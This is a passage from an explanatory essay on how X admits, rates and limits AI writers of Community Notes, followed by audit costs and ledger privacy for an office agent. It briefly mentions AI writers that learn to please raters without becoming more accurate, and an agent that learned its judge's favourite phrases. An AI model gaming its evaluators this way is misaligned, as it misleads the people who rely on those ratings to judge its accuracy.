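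*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by the team that runs the programme, sets out the current rules. A new AI writer must first pass three automatic tests on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a classifier for abuse, and enough must resemble notes that people have found helpful. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

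After that, a writer's standing is a daily quota. It depends on their hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number of notes counted.

| Hit rate | Maximum notes per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

For example, a writer with 100 notes, of which 18 are rated helpful, 3 unhelpful and 79 undecided, has a hit rate of 15%. The quota grows gradually, to at most five times the writer's recent daily average, but it can shrink much faster. If three of the last five notes with a verdict were unhelpful, the quota drops to five notes a day, and if eight of the last ten were, it drops to two.

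The rules also deal with missing feedback. X uses the better of a writer's two hit rates, one for its last 100 notes and one for the last 14 days. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. A deleted note still counts as a submission, because otherwise a writer could raise its hit rate by deleting notes that are doing badly.

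By these measures the AI writers do well. In June 2026, the largest of them wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. The same team at X runs this writer, though Miller and colleagues say it must follow the same rules as the others. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside study covering September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But 71.5% of the AI notes still had too few ratings for a verdict.

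Hit rates also depend on timing. The preprint *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes by the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% were shown, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had the higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18, even though ranking by the share of notes shown would have put the human notes first.

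### Helpful is not the same as true

None of these figures measures accuracy. Raters in that experiment who found fault with a note could give a reason. They called AI notes "incorrect" 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6%, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI notes did better on source quality and neutral language but worse on whether the post needed a note at all, often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

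People who usually disagree are less likely to share a bias, so their agreement is better evidence than a simple majority. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in several languages, reports that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some fields. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), however, an automated checker classified 14.0% of the health notes rated helpful as incorrect. That figure relies on a language model, although two experts also reviewed 89 of the disputed notes.

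A false note can also do harm before anyone has rated it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that in October 2025 an AI writer misdated a new video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of the note spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. Raters did stop other false notes, including one that called the sitting president a private citizen.

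The difference between helpfulness and truth matters more as AI writers learn from past ratings, because they may get better at pleasing raters without becoming more accurate, like the agent that learned its judge's favourite phrases. It also matters more when a few writers produce most of the notes. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. Helpfulness ratings can't establish how accurate a writer is, but X could have experts check a random sample of each writer's displayed notes against the evidence. If 59 sampled notes from one writer all proved accurate, X could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of that writer's displayed notes were wrong.

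### Costs, privacy and smaller designs

Measuring usually takes more resources than any other part of these systems. In the one PROCTOR run with full accounts, the three language-model roles used about 15,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to diagnose, draft and review a change, while running the tests used about 45 million. On X, measuring takes volunteers' time. R Street Institute calculates that it took 304 ratings to get one AI note shown and 908 for one human note. At its estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is about 8 hours of work for an AI note and 23 for a human one.

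Whether an audit prevents enough harm to justify its cost depends largely on how many decisions the agent makes. At \$5 per check, an audit of 59 claims costs \$295. Suppose 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong and each error costs \$20. Errors then cost \$20,000 a year if the agent makes 20,000 decisions, but only \$200 if it makes 200, which is less than the audit costs. A small office can't save much by checking fewer claims, because showing that fewer than 5% of 200 claims are wrong still takes 51 checks that find no errors.

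The ledger also creates a privacy problem, since it records where employees work, what others said about them and who said it, and nobody can delete an entry if the list is append-only. The company can keep the personal details in a separate store with a deletion date, and put only a random reference number, the kind of question, the source and the outcome in the ledger. The source's score can then still be calculated from the counts after the details are deleted. Replacing each name with a code calculated from it would not protect employees if somebody could run every employee's name through the same calculation and compare the results. The office agent needs only the scores and counts, so it should have no access to the details of past cases.

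Many offices need only part of this design. If an office almost never learns the outcomes, its ledger will fill with pending entries and produce no useful scores. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, people can correct them as they appear. In both cases, each note should still carry its source and date, and a person should approve anything irreversible. A company that gets ten requests a year for the payroll folder should have its agent ask the payroll manager each time.
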